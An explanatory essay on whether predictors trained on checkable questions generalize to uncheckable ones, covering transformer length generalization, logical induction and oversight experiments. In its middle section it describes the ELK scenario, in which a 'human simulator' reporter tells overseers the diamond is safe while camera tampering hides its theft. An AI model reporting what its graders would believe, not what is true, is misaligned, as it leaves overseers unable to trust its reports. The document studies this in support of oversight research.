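# Can predictors trained on checkable computations be trusted on uncheckable ones?

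## What counts as checkable, and how a predictor is trained and tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. Engineers train one by giving it questions with known answers and changing the weights until its outputs match those answers. A predictor is a network trained this way to output the result of a computation, or a judgement, without an outside program running the computation. It will produce an output for almost any question, including questions quite unlike those in its training. Training requires known answers, but people often want predictors for questions without them, because the computation would take too long to run or the work is too difficult for anyone to judge. Whether the outputs can be trusted on such questions is a problem in machine learning theory and in AI safety, where researchers look for ways to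 supervise AI systems on work that people cannot verify.

A question is checkable if the trainer can obtain or confirm its correct answer with an acceptable amount of time, money and computation, and uncheckable otherwise. The boundary therefore moves as budgets and hardware change. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take years, but multiplying proposed factors together takes a moment, so the question is checkable even if the trainer could never have answered it. Wei proposes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* that the ease of training AI on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. If that is roughly right, training will continue to concentrate on checkable tasks.

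### Twenty digits and a hundred years

In *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add whole numbers of up to 20 digits. They generated 20 million sums, with every pairing of lengths equally common, and trained each network for a day on a single graphics processor. Then they tested the networks on longer numbers, up to 100 digits and in some cases beyond. A calculator supplies the correct sum even at 100 digits, so the tester can check every answer.

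A program that would take a century to run is harder to check than addition. Arbital's *Learning and logic*, an essay from a website that explains mathematics and AI, describes a similar case, in which a program is simple to define but prohibitively difficult to evaluate, and a learner can train only on statements simple enough for somebody to establish their truth. The trainer can run the century-long program for a second, an hour or a day, record its state each time, and train a network to predict the state from the program's text and the running time. The network will also output a prediction for the state after a hundred years, but there is no recorded state to compare it with.

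The extrapolation is also far larger. Going from 20 digits to 100 multiplies the length by five, while going from a day to a century multiplies it by about 36,500. But a small extrapolation would raise the same difficulty if nobody could carry out the longer run.

### How the network produces a sum

Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. Before a transformer processes a text, software splits it into tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a single character. Because the software may group several digits into one token, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*, put spaces between digits to make each digit a separate token. The question 29 + 57 then becomes five tokens.

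The network's output is a probability for every token that could come next. In training, software compares these probabilities with the token that in fact comes next and shifts the weights so as to make that token more probable. For a question x with an answer y made of T tokens, training raises the quantity

log p(y | x) = log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1}),

so each answer token depends on the question and on the answer tokens before it. In use, the software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Researchers often write numbers backwards for this reason, units first. The leading digit of a sum can depend on a carry from the far end, whereas a units-first answer needs only two digits and one carry at each step.

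In a single run, or pass, the tokens go through a stack of layers. Each layer contains an operation called attention, which calculates, for every token, how much weight to give each of the tokens available to it, then blends their information in those proportions. To get the units digit of a sum right, the network has to put the weight on the units digits of the two numbers. The designer fixes the number of layers in advance (sixteen in the main networks of McLeish and colleagues), so every pass has the same number of successive stages, however hard the question is. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (Zhou, Bradley and colleagues, 2023) points out that a transformer therefore cannot directly imitate a loop with an arbitrary number of repetitions, although running it again for each new token supplies a kind of outer loop. If one of the sixteen-layer networks had to give the century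 program's result in one token, it would have to compute that result within sixteen layers.

Attention compares the contents of tokens but by itself ignores their order, so it could not distinguish 29 from 92. Designers usually add a positional encoding, a signal that marks where each token stands. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) showed that a network can recover positions without this signal if each token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, as in most language models. Addition still depends heavily on position. People line digits up in columns before they add, and the network needs some equivalent, so the choice of encoding has become a research subject.

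A scratchpad is a set of intermediate steps that the model writes out before its final answer. In Nye and colleagues' example for 29 + 57, the training text first records that 9 + 7 gives 6 with 1 to carry, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8 with nothing to carry, and then gives the answer, 86. The model makes another pass through its layers for each token it writes, and later passes can use the carry because it is in the text. This alone doesn't show whether scratchpads help with longer sums. They are of limited help with the century program, because writing out every step would amount to running the program, and a predictor is useful there only if it can skip most of the steps.

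### Marking the answers

The training range is the span of lengths or difficulties in the training examples, here 1 to 20 digits. Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any in that range. To measure it, Kazemnejad and colleagues defined a function that assigns each question a length, trained the network on questions up to a threshold L, and tested it on longer ones. They mostly used L = 20 and tested at lengths up to 40.

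A held-out test uses questions that the trainer kept out of the training data. There are about 10⁴⁰ pairs of 20-digit numbers, so a network trained on 20 million sums cannot pass by memorizing answers. But if the held-out questions come from within the training range, the score does not directly measure how well the network adds 21-digit numbers.

The usual score is exact-match accuracy, the share of test items on which the whole output is right. This is a severe measure, since a network that got each digit right 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get only about 37% of 100-digit answers entirely right. Recent work still uses exact match. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) reports experiments on binary addition, with training on lengths below 20 and testing on lengths from 20 to 60. An answer counts as correct only if the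 network also stops in the right place.

High accuracy within the training range can come from a shortcut, a rule that gives the right answers there but isn't the intended procedure. For example, a rule that relied on twenty memorised columns would add 20-digit numbers correctly but couldn't add a twenty-first column. Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, trained ten networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All ten were perfect on held-out sums within the training range, but their accuracy on longer sums varied widely.

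### Longer, harder, or beyond confirmation

Discussions of this subject often conflate several gaps between training and use, including length and difficulty. The 100-digit sum is an example of a gap in length. Difficulty can change even when length stays the same. For example, 99999 + 00001 requires a carry in every column, while 12345 + 11111 requires none. Easy-to-hard generalization means performing correctly on hard examples after training only on easy ones.

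Difficulty is much harder to measure than length, because what people find hard may not be what a network gets wrong. In Zhou and colleagues' addition experiments, errors were about equally common in sums with and without carries. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) therefore uses difficulty scores computed from models' behaviour, with no human ratings.

The remaining gap is between answers that somebody can confirm and answers that nobody can. Whether an answer can be checked depends more on the trainer's situation than on the form of the question. The sum of two numbers with a million digits each is very long but checkable, while a question about whether a particular experiment supports a disputed conclusion may fit on one line and have no agreed answer. The century program is both very long and uncheckable, which may be why it is easy to confuse the two properties.

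Uncheckable questions also differ from one another. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, place research tasks on a spectrum from crisp, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree, to fuzzy, where clear criteria are missing. They worry most about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is systematically flawed, such as estimating from many related studies whether an AI system is safe. The century program has one definite answer, and only a lack of computing time keeps us from knowing it. More computing time would not by itself settle a dispute over what a body of evidence means. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* likewise rejects the idea that hard-to-verify tasks form a single natural kind.

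### Experiments with hidden answers

Bowkis and colleagues observe that nobody can directly measure how well a predictor does on questions whose answers nobody can check. Experimenters therefore simulate this situation by hiding answers they have. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) gave some training methods only labelled easy examples and others only unlabelled hard ones, then scored the results using correct labels that would be unavailable in a real case. *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024) distinguishes hard tasks for which human supervision may be missing from those for which it exists but is unreliable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) simulated unreliable supervision by training large language models on error-prone labels from small ones.

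People can also fill the roles in such a test. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) develops a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra had proposed. It needs a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people and less capable than experts. For example, non-clinicians might try to get sound medical advice from a language model without help from clinicians, who only judge the result at the end. The design is meant to test scalable oversight, the methods by which a weaker overseer can supervise work that it could not judge unaided.

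The addition experiment also imitates an uncheckable case by withholding known answers until scoring. Withheld answers still tend to influence results. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that they compared results with the true labels many times while improving their methods, although they held back their largest model and about half of their language tasks. Zhou and colleagues plot the best of ten training runs in their main addition results, and picking the best run at 100 digits requires the answers at 100 digits. Someone using ten networks to predict the output of the century program might get ten different answers and have no way to choose between them. McLeish and colleagues report the average over three runs, which is closer to what such a person could expect.

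The stand-in tasks may also be too easy. Large models train on text that already contains much human-level work, so getting correct answers out of them may be easier than getting out knowledge that no human has written down. Burns and colleagues note this difference themselves. Canavan and colleagues add that standard test sets are unusually tidy, with balanced labels and only questions the model can answer. How far a good result carries over depends on how closely the stand-in task resembles the real one, which is a matter of judgement.

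### What it could mean to trust an answer

*Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2024) describes a student, Bob, who asks a language model an algebra question and gets the answer 42. Bob has read that the model scores 90% on algebra tests, but he can't tell from that score whether to believe this answer, partly because "trust" can mean several things.

Trusting a predictor could mean expecting it to be right every time, as people expect of a calculator. No finite test can establish this. If a network gets all of 1,000 random sums right, the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that its error rate on sums of that kind is below about 0.3%. Showing that the error rate is zero takes an argument about how the network works.

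A more modest meaning is that the predictor is right at a known rate. Amit and colleagues call a model α-correct if, for a question drawn at random from a given distribution, the probability of a correct output is at least α. Because the rate is tied to that distribution, measuring it on 20-digit sums doesn't establish the rate for 100-digit sums. We can measure the new rate with a calculator, but we can't do the same for programs that take a century to run, because we have no sample of their outputs to check the predictor against.

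Trust could also mean that users can detect the predictor's errors. A user can tolerate frequent mistakes if a separate program rejects them, or if the predictor attaches low confidence to the answers it is likely to get wrong. Without such help, errors can be hard to notice. Zhou and colleagues examined failures on 100-digit sums and found that, excluding two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the errors were single wrong digits. An answer with one wrong digit looks like any other 100-digit number. Casting out nines, which compares the remainders of the numbers on division by nine, would catch every such error except a 0 in place of a 9 or the reverse, without redoing the sum. No equally general check is available for the output of an arbitrary program.

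There are three views on whether a predictor's answers to uncheckable questions should be trusted. The first is that they should not, because success on checkable questions is too weak a reason to expect success where nobody could notice failure. The second is that they should if the network has learned the procedure itself, since a correct procedure stays correct on larger inputs. The third is that an answer should be trusted only if its parts can be checked, whatever the network has learned.

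## The case against trusting answers nobody can check

In an Arbital essay on learning and logic, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gives the main reason for doubting answers to uncheckable questions. Physicists who want to know the mass of the Higgs boson, for example, have no known answer to compare a learner's estimate with. Christiano chose logic as the simplest example because a logical statement can have a precise meaning and still be far too complex for anyone to evaluate.

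A predictor trained to judge whether statements are true would get no training on the ones too complex to settle. Christiano doubts that learners will generalize reliably to a domain where nobody can tell whether they are generalizing correctly. Training on people's best guesses about complex statements doesn't solve the problem, because it produces a predictor of those guesses rather than of the statements' truth.

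Christiano finds this kind of generalization plausible for simple functions such as multiplication. A short rule gives the product of any two numbers of any length, but no comparable rule determines whether an arbitrary mathematical statement is true. Judging that draws on many abilities, and he expects any good estimator to be complex and messy. He would not be surprised if models that did well on easy statements behaved pathologically on very hard ones.

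In number theory, a pattern can hold in every case anyone has computed and still fail later. A formula called the logarithmic integral estimates how many primes there are up to a given number. Wherever mathematicians have computed the exact count, the estimate is too high. But J. E. Littlewood proved in 1914 that it is too low for infinitely many numbers. A predictor that learned from the computed cases that the estimate is always too high would be right in every case checked so far but wrong about some larger numbers.

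Christiano allows that he might one day be convinced that controlling AI has to rest on generalizing from checkable answers to uncheckable ones. When he wrote, he still hoped to avoid this, and he sketched an alternative in which a second learner looks for inconsistencies in the first one's answers.

### What somebody could test

Jessica Taylor made the argument more precise by asking how a learned component affects the rest of an AI system. She distinguishes three situations.

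In the safest one, the component affects the system only through behaviour that is easy to test. Her example is a predictor of what a person would answer after thinking for a short time. Anyone could test it on any given question by asking the person, though nobody will test it on every question. Suppose engineers have ten candidate predictors and know only that one of them is good. Whenever the candidates disagree substantially, the engineers can ask the person and mark down the ones that were wrong. This takes some of the person's time, but it gives the engineers a predictor about as good as the best candidate. A program that searches for solutions to logical puzzles is similar, because a proposed solution is easy to check.

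In the second situation, the one Christiano worries about, the behaviour that matters can't be tested but resembles behaviour that can. Engineers might test predictions of what a person would say after up to two weeks of thought, then use the predictor for ten weeks of thought, which would be too expensive to observe. As with the ten networks and the century program, the ten candidates might agree on every two-week answer but disagree on the ten-week ones. Taylor shares Christiano's pessimism but doesn't call the situation hopeless, since the resemblance might be enough. She also thinks relying on that resemblance may turn out to be necessary.

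The problem is worst when the behaviour that matters resembles nothing that can be tested. Taylor imagines a system built to make paperclips, which has to find the concept "paperclip" inside its own learned model of the world. Engineers can test whether the concept predicts what photographs of paperclips look like, but they can learn little from this about whether the system would still be making paperclips if it followed a plan involving an entirely new technology. She thinks human values pose the same difficulty. A model can predict what people do without having identified what they value, so accurate predictions are weak evidence that it has the values right.

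### Many functions, one score

The ten candidates illustrate a general point, usually called underdetermination. Let f be the function that gives the true answer to every question, and let C be the set of checkable questions. Training and testing can compare a predictor g with f only on C. If another function h satisfies

h(x) = g(x) for every x in C,

then g and h will get the same score on every test that anybody can run, whatever they do elsewhere. And there are many such functions. With m uncheckable yes-or-no questions, 2^m functions agree with f on all of C, and only one of them is right about everything else. Ten uncheckable questions already allow 1,024 possibilities. Scores can't select among these. The selection depends on the learner's inductive bias, its tendency to settle on some functions over others that fit the data equally well.

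György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Statistical Learning* that statistical learning is not enough for sound deduction, which requires exact learning, meaning correctness on every input. Part of their evidence was that leading AI systems regularly failed easy deductive problems. Systems have improved a great deal since, but the logical point still holds, because a low average error does not guarantee correctness on every input.

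An obvious objection is that underdetermination alone can't justify distrust, because it applies to all learning from examples, including predictions that people rightly rely on. Most of the 2^m functions are also absurd. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, give the example of a function that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it outputs "banana". They set such functions aside because they expect ordinary regularization, which discourages needlessly complicated solutions, to rule them out. A serious version of the argument therefore needs an alternative to the true answer that a learner might plausibly find.

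Their report, published by the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that Christiano founded, describes such a rival. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. A predictor takes a proposed sequence of actions and forecasts what the camera will show, and people approve the sequences whose forecasts look good. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and one might let a thief take the diamond and leave the camera showing a picture of it. The predictor would have to represent the tampering in some form to forecast the picture, so the engineers would like to ask it directly whether the diamond is still there.

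Christiano and colleagues therefore add a component, the reporter, which answers questions using the predictor's internal calculations. They train it on scenes simple enough for people to be confident about what happened, and hope it will also answer honestly about complicated ones. This seems plausible to them at first sight, because the predictor's calculations already represent what is happening and the reporter only has to put that into words. They call a reporter that does this a direct translator.

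But another reporter, which Christiano and colleagues call the human simulator, would get exactly the same training score. It would work out what a person would conclude from the forecast video and the actions, and give that as its answer. On simple scenes, the person's conclusion is true, so the two reporters agree. If the diamond is stolen but the video still shows it in place, the direct translator reports the theft, while the human simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

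The human simulator is a far more natural alternative to the direct translator than the "banana" function is, because it reproduces the process by which people produced the training labels. If the labellers make even a few mistakes, the human simulator will score better than the direct translator because it copies those mistakes.

Cleverer labelling doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a person operating the vault secretly exploits one of a hundred weaknesses in the camera software, then supplies the correct label. A reporter that imitated an observer who thought of only three other weaknesses would miss the tampering and get the label wrong. But a reporter that imitated an observer who checked all hundred would get every such label right, and it would still fail on tampering that no person could understand.

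These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method as soon as they can describe a plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would produce. They thus show that a reporter that answers easy questions well may only be telling people what they would believe anyway. How often real training produces something similar is an empirical question, and later sections discuss evidence that models learn to please their graders.

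The rival is also a more serious problem for some questions than for others. In the century program, a machine records the states used for training, so the predictor has no human opinion to imitate. Other rivals remain, because the program might contain a counter that changes its behaviour after fifty years, and a predictor that ignored the counter would match every recorded run. But somebody could at least find the counter by reading the program. When the labels are human judgements about difficult research, "the answer the checker would accept" fits every label, including the wrong ones.

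### An early guess that spoils a later one

Besides failing to distinguish a good predictor from a bad one, training can favour the bad one. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant (2015) found an example in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*, while studying how to assign probabilities to the results of computations too long to run.

A person who has no time to calculate the ten-thousandth digit of π can reasonably give a 10% probability that it is a 7, even though the digit is already fixed. The standard laws of probability don't allow this, because they require anyone who is certain of the rules of arithmetic to be equally certain of everything that follows from them, including every digit of π. Researchers call the missing theory of such probabilities logical uncertainty.

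Garrabrant's predictor tries to predict each bit in an endless sequence output by a machine E. It doesn't have time to compute bit N before predicting it, but it can compute a much shorter stretch at the start of the sequence. It draws small programs at random, favouring short ones, and runs each for a limited time. It keeps drawing until it finds a program that reproduces every bit computed so far, then uses that program's output for bit N as its prediction. The predictor thus uses checkable questions to select a program for answering one it can't yet check.

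Garrabrant had reason to expect this to work. If a program gave poor probabilities on some recognizable class of questions, a version modified to give the right ones would do better on that class. Its advantage would grow without limit as more answers came in, and would eventually outweigh the penalty for its extra length.

A month later Garrabrant gave a concrete case in which it fails. Take a function f whose values are 0 or 1. Computing f(n) takes about 2^n steps, and no faster method predicts it better than a coin that comes up 1 with probability 1/3. The machine E is defined by

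E(2k) = f(2k),

E(2k+1) = f(2k+1) XOR f(10^k),

where XOR gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and otherwise gives 0.

Programs that predict E(n) get about n² steps, far fewer than f(n) requires, so the right probability of a 1 at an even position is 1/3. An odd position involves two bits that look like independent tosses of the same coin. The probability that exactly one of them is a 1 is 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9.

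The trouble comes at positions that are powers of ten. These are even, so E(10^k) equals f(10^k), and the right probability that it is 1 is 1/3. But f(10^k) also went into the much earlier bit E(2k+1), and the program has already assigned probability 4/9 to that bit being 1. At position 10^k the program has about 100^k steps available, which is far too few to compute f(10^k) but more than enough to compute f(2k+1), which takes about 2 × 4^k.

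Suppose f(2k+1) is 0. Then E(2k+1) and E(10^k) are the same bit. A program that gives different answers for the two positions must have one wrong, and any program with a wrong answer is eventually thrown out. The remaining programs therefore repeat their earlier answer, so the probability of a 1 is 4/9. If f(2k+1) is 1, the two bits are opposites, the remaining programs reverse their earlier answer, and the probability is 5/9. As k grows, the prediction keeps switching between 4/9 and 5/9 and never settles on 1/3.

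The incentive can be measured by comparing a program that repeats or reverses its old guess as required with one that correctly makes a fresh guess, giving 1 with probability 1/3. If the true bit is 1, the fresh guess is right a third of the time, so the copying program is three times as likely to get both positions right. If the true bit is 0, it is one and a half times as likely. The copying program's advantage therefore grows by a factor of at least 1.5 at every power of ten and exceeds 3,300 after twenty of them, so the selection process drives out the program with the right probabilities.

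The earlier guess has this effect even though it contains no information about f(10^k), since the program made it without knowing either of the bits involved. Learning f(2k+1) later should change the probability of E(2k+1), but the program has already given that answer, so it can avoid a contradiction only by distorting the new one. Joint scoring causes this problem because it rewards a program for being right about everything at once.

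The construction is limited evidence about neural networks. Garrabrant suspected that every method of this type must fail, but had not written up a formal proof. Standard network training also scores each answer token given the correct earlier tokens, so it does not reward the network for staying consistent with its own past mistakes. A training method that rewards a long output only when every part is right comes closer to Garrabrant's scoring. The example does establish that systematically wrong probabilities on the next answer can accompany, and even produce, an excellent record on checked answers.

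### Algorithms that avoid the mistake

Later work showed that the failure isn't inevitable. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) set a standard that a good method should meet. It uses enormous numbers written with arrows. 3↑3 is 3³, or 27, and 3↑↑3 is 3²⁷, about 7.6 trillion. 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of threes about 7.6 trillion levels high, and probably nobody will ever know its first digit. But it is a power of three, and the first digits of powers of three follow Benford's law, under which a number starts with the digit d with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/d), or about 30.1% for the digit 1.

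A method passes the Benford test if its probability for "the first digit is a 1" approaches 30.1% as the number of arrows grows. The test assumes that the first digits in this sequence follow Benford's law and contain no further pattern that could be computed quickly. Since anyone could pass by writing 30.1% into the program, the paper also defines a general version. It covers every class of statements that is quick to recognize and whose pattern of true and false no quick method of picking out a subset can distinguish from tosses of a weighted coin. The method's probabilities must approach the coin's weight in every such class.

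The paper gives an algorithm that provably passes. For each statement, it searches for a simple class containing the statement, checks that no easily defined part of the class has a noticeably different frequency of truth, and uses the frequency among the members already settled as its probability. Because the algorithm works with frequencies within a class, a program's guess about one statement can't distort its answer to another. The algorithm is much too slow to use, and its probabilities aren't guaranteed to become consistent with one another in the long run.

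*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) went considerably further, with a method that treats probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 70 cents means a probability of 70%. Each day a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements, and trading programs buy and sell shares at the posted prices. A trader is efficient if its running time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. It exploits the market if its possible losses stay bounded while its possible gains don't. A logical inductor is a sequence of prices that no efficient trader can exploit, and the paper constructs one that a computer could in principle calculate.

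*Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) calls *Logical Induction* the crown jewel of the literature on logical uncertainty. It also points out that if a market paid only when somebody proved a statement, its prices would reflect only provability. Logical induction instead values a trader's holdings under every assignment of truth and falsehood consistent with what has been proved so far. A trader can therefore profit when the prices of a statement and its negation don't add up to $1, even if nobody ever proves either.

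The market also shows what was wrong with the predictor that wavered between 4/9 and 5/9. Suppose a share in "E(10^k) is 1" pays out a dollar a third of the time. A trader who sells it gains about 11 cents on average at a price of 4/9 of a dollar, and about 22 cents at 5/9. If prices kept wavering in this range, an efficient trader could make unlimited profit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove several guarantees about sequences of statements that an efficient program can write out, one per day. The inductor's probability for the nth statement on day n approaches 1 if every statement is provable, however long the proofs are, and 0 if every statement is disprovable. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but no general proof of this exists. The inductor will eventually assign a high probability to each new input producing one of those three outputs, long before anybody could run the program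 on it. Its probabilities for 0, 1 and 2 will also approach a sum of 1. If the truth of the statements appears random with frequency p under every test built efficiently from the market's prices, the probabilities approach p.

Similar results hold for whether programs stop. If every program in an efficiently generated sequence eventually stops, the inductor learns to assign each one a probability near 1 of stopping. If none of them ever stops, it learns to assign almost no probability to their stopping within any computable time limit, even when nobody can prove that they run forever.

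These results counter the suggestion that nobody could have good grounds for predicting a computation too long to run, but they don't remove Christiano's worry about a learner that gets no feedback. In most of the examples, the theorem-prover eventually settles each statement, so the learner can later train on questions that were once too hard to check. One theorem guarantees that the average error shrinks to zero on the explicit condition that an efficient program can find out how the earlier predictions turned out before the next one is due. A network that engineers train on easy questions and then leave unchanged gets no such feedback, and nobody has shown that ordinary training produces a logical inductor.

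The guarantees also hold only in the limit. "Approaches 1" means that for any margin of error, there is some day after which the probability for each day's new statement stays within that margin of 1. The theorem puts no bound on how late that day may be. Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this by taking a logical inductor and setting all its probabilities on day 23 to zero. The result is still a logical inductor, because the definition allows any finite number of bad days. They also say that their own algorithm has an "abysmal runtime".

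More computing power would not fully solve the problem. Garrabrant and colleagues also prove that no program can take an arbitrary provable statement and a margin of error and calculate a day after which the inductor's probability is sure to stay within that margin of 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given statement is provable, which is impossible. Somebody who asked a logical inductor about the century program would eventually get a good answer, but would have no general way to calculate whether it would arrive before the hundred years are up.

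## The case for trusting a predictor that has learned the procedure

A huge number of functions fit any set of training examples, but training favors some over others. Suppose it tends to settle on the simplest one the network can express, and suppose the real procedure is simpler than any rival. Then training should find the procedure. A correct procedure for addition works on 2,000-digit numbers as well as on 20-digit ones, so people could trust the predictor on unchecked sums for the same reason they trust a calculator.

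The preference for simple functions is real, at least in small networks. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) proposed that a network's possible weight settings produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the idea on functions that take seven bits and return one. Such a function has 128 possible inputs. They trained networks on 64 of them and tested on the rest, so 2⁶⁴ functions, about 2 × 10¹⁹, fit the training half perfectly. A learner that chose among these at random did no better than chance on the test half. The trained networks did much better when the target function was simple, meaning that its table of 128 outputs compresses well, and poorly when it was very complex. If K(f) measures how hard the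 table of a function f is to compress, the probability that random weights produce f is at most roughly

2^(−aK(f) + b),

where a and b are constants. The limit falls exponentially as complexity rises.

When Mingard and colleagues weakened this preference by starting the networks with larger random weights, accuracy on simple targets dropped significantly, so the preference depends partly on how engineers set up the network. The test inputs were also the same size as the training inputs. A claim about longer inputs needs a measure of simplicity that applies to procedures for inputs of every length.

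### A programming language for transformers

In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou and colleagues use the length of a program in a language suited to transformers. They start from RASP, which Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed in 2021 with operations that match those of a transformer layer. One kind of operation applies the same function at every position in a sequence. Another imitates attention by marking, for each position, the positions up to that point whose contents pass some comparison, then averaging the values there. RASP has no loops or branches, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

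RASP still allows operations that a transformer could perform with hand-picked weights but would be unlikely to learn. Zhou and colleagues therefore define a restricted version, RASP-L (the L is for "learnable"). Ordinary values must be whole numbers that fit in eight bits, so that a network could memorize any operation on them. Positions can be arbitrarily large, but a program may only compare them or step to the next or previous one. It can't halve a position, for example, because position signals that support halving on 20-token inputs may not support it on 50-token ones. RASP-L also adds the option of taking the smallest or largest marked value.

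With that addition, sorting a list of any length takes one line: mark every number larger than the one just written, and write the smallest of them. Given the list 4, 12, 3, 7, a network that has already written 3 and 4 would mark 12 and 7, then write 7.

The RASP-L conjecture is that a transformer is likely to generalize to longer inputs if three conditions hold. A single transformer must be able to perform the task at every length. A short RASP-L program must describe how to do it. And the training examples must be varied enough that no shorter program fits them but fails on other inputs. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this generalization happens because transformers tend to learn the shortest RASP-L program that fits the training set. They treat this as a plausible mechanism and don't claim that a trained network's weights will resemble the program.

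### Counting, copying and parity

In the counting task, the prompt gives two numbers, such as 2 and 5, and the network must write 2, 3, 4, 5 and an end marker. A short program finds the most recent start marker and reads the two numbers after it. If it has written nothing yet, it writes the first number. If the last number written equals the second number in the prompt, it writes the end marker. Otherwise it adds one to the last number and writes the result.

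None of these steps depends on how long the count is. Each number from 0 to 154 was also a single token, and the training prompts drew on the whole range. So short counts could teach the network every "plus one" it needed, and a longer count only required it to repeat the same steps more times.

Copying a string is similarly easy if no symbol repeats. The network looks in the original string for the symbol it has just written, then writes the one that follows. But if the string contains only two different symbols, each occurs many times and this search no longer works. The network has to keep track of its exact place, which takes position arithmetic that RASP-L does not allow.

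Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an even or odd number of 1s, has no known short RASP-L program either. The obvious method reads one bit at a time and reverses a running answer at every 1, but that takes one sequential step per bit. Another method counts all the 1s at once and checks whether the total is even. RASP-L allows the count but restricts it as it restricts positions, so a program can compare the total with other values but can't directly test whether it is even.

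A change of format makes parity easy. Zhou and colleagues put a label before each bit and had the network write the label of each 1, followed by the running answer. For the string 00110, with labels a to e, it writes "+ c − d +", where + means an even number of 1s so far and − means an odd number. Each step only requires finding the next 1 and reversing the last sign, which a short program can do. The network now repeats this step as it writes, instead of doing all the repetition inside a single pass.

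Labels help with addition too. In the plain format, the network has to calculate positions to line up the digits, but if corresponding digits share a label, it can search for the matching label. As before, writing the units first keeps the carries simple.

### Results on longer inputs

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, most of them with six layers, on examples whose lengths were spread evenly from 1 to a maximum. They generally ran each experiment 20 times and reported the median.

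| Task | Short RASP-L program | Longest training input | Accuracy on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Yes | 50 | Near perfect at 100 |
| Finding the most frequent symbol | Yes | 10 | About 50% at 60 |
| Copying without repeated symbols | Yes | 40 | Perfect at 50 |
| Sorting | Yes | 35 | Strong at 50 |
| Copying with two symbols | None known | Various | Failure at 50 |
| Plain addition and plain parity | None known | Various | No better than chance at 5 or more extra tokens |
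| Addition, labelled and units first | Yes | Over 40 | Most runs perfect at 50 |
| Parity, labelled with running answer | Yes | 40 | All runs perfect at 50 |

The pattern fits the conjecture, although several of the successes extend the range by only ten tokens or digits. The results date from 2023, and networks have since added much longer numbers.

Variety in the training data mattered as well. Networks trained on counts of a single length didn't generalize at all. When the digits were labeled and the leading digit came first, networks added longer random numbers well but failed on 50-digit sums with the longest possible chain of carries. Such chains are rare in random sums, so a rule that ignored them would have fitted nearly all the training data. When Zhou and colleagues made carry chains of every length equally common in training, the networks generalized to the difficult sums too.

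Some scratchpads did not help. In one for parity, the network wrote the last digit of the total number of 1s and then the answer, without working through the string step by step, and this scratchpad produced no significant generalization. Another made networks worse at finding the most frequent symbol. The conjecture accounts for this, because a scratchpad can make the next token harder to compute than the original answer.

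To test whether the networks had learned to count, Zhou and colleagues replaced the correct counts with random numbers. The networks still almost always wrote the last number plus one, as the program would. But some of them, especially those trained on shorter counts, wrote the end marker too early or failed to write it when it was due. The early endings occurred even on random sequences no longer than those in training. A network can therefore learn most of a procedure and still fail on long inputs because of one faulty step.

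### Later evidence for and against

Nobody had fully formalized RASP-L, which made it hard to prove that a task had no RASP-L program. In *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) used C-RASP, a more precise language built around counting. They proved that an idealized form of training succeeds on the tasks C-RASP can express. They also trained real networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested them on up to 150. In one set of 17 simple formal languages, each a set of strings defined by a rule, they found C-RASP programs for 13 and proved that none existed for the other four. The networks generalized to the longer inputs only on the 13 with programs.

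More direct evidence comes from inside the networks. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) translated trained transformers into programs and deleted the parts that made little difference. One network that found the most frequent symbol became a program of 16,201,616 lines, which they cut to three. They recovered short programs for all eight algorithmic tasks and nine of the 14 formal languages on which networks generalized, but for none of the tasks on which networks failed to generalize.

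This supports the claim that a network can learn a procedure, but a program counted as a match if it agreed with the network on at least 90% of inputs, so the two could disagree on up to 10%. The random starting weights could also affect whether a network generalized, so even when a short program for a task exists, a particular network may not have learned it. It is still unknown whether language models contain similar programs.

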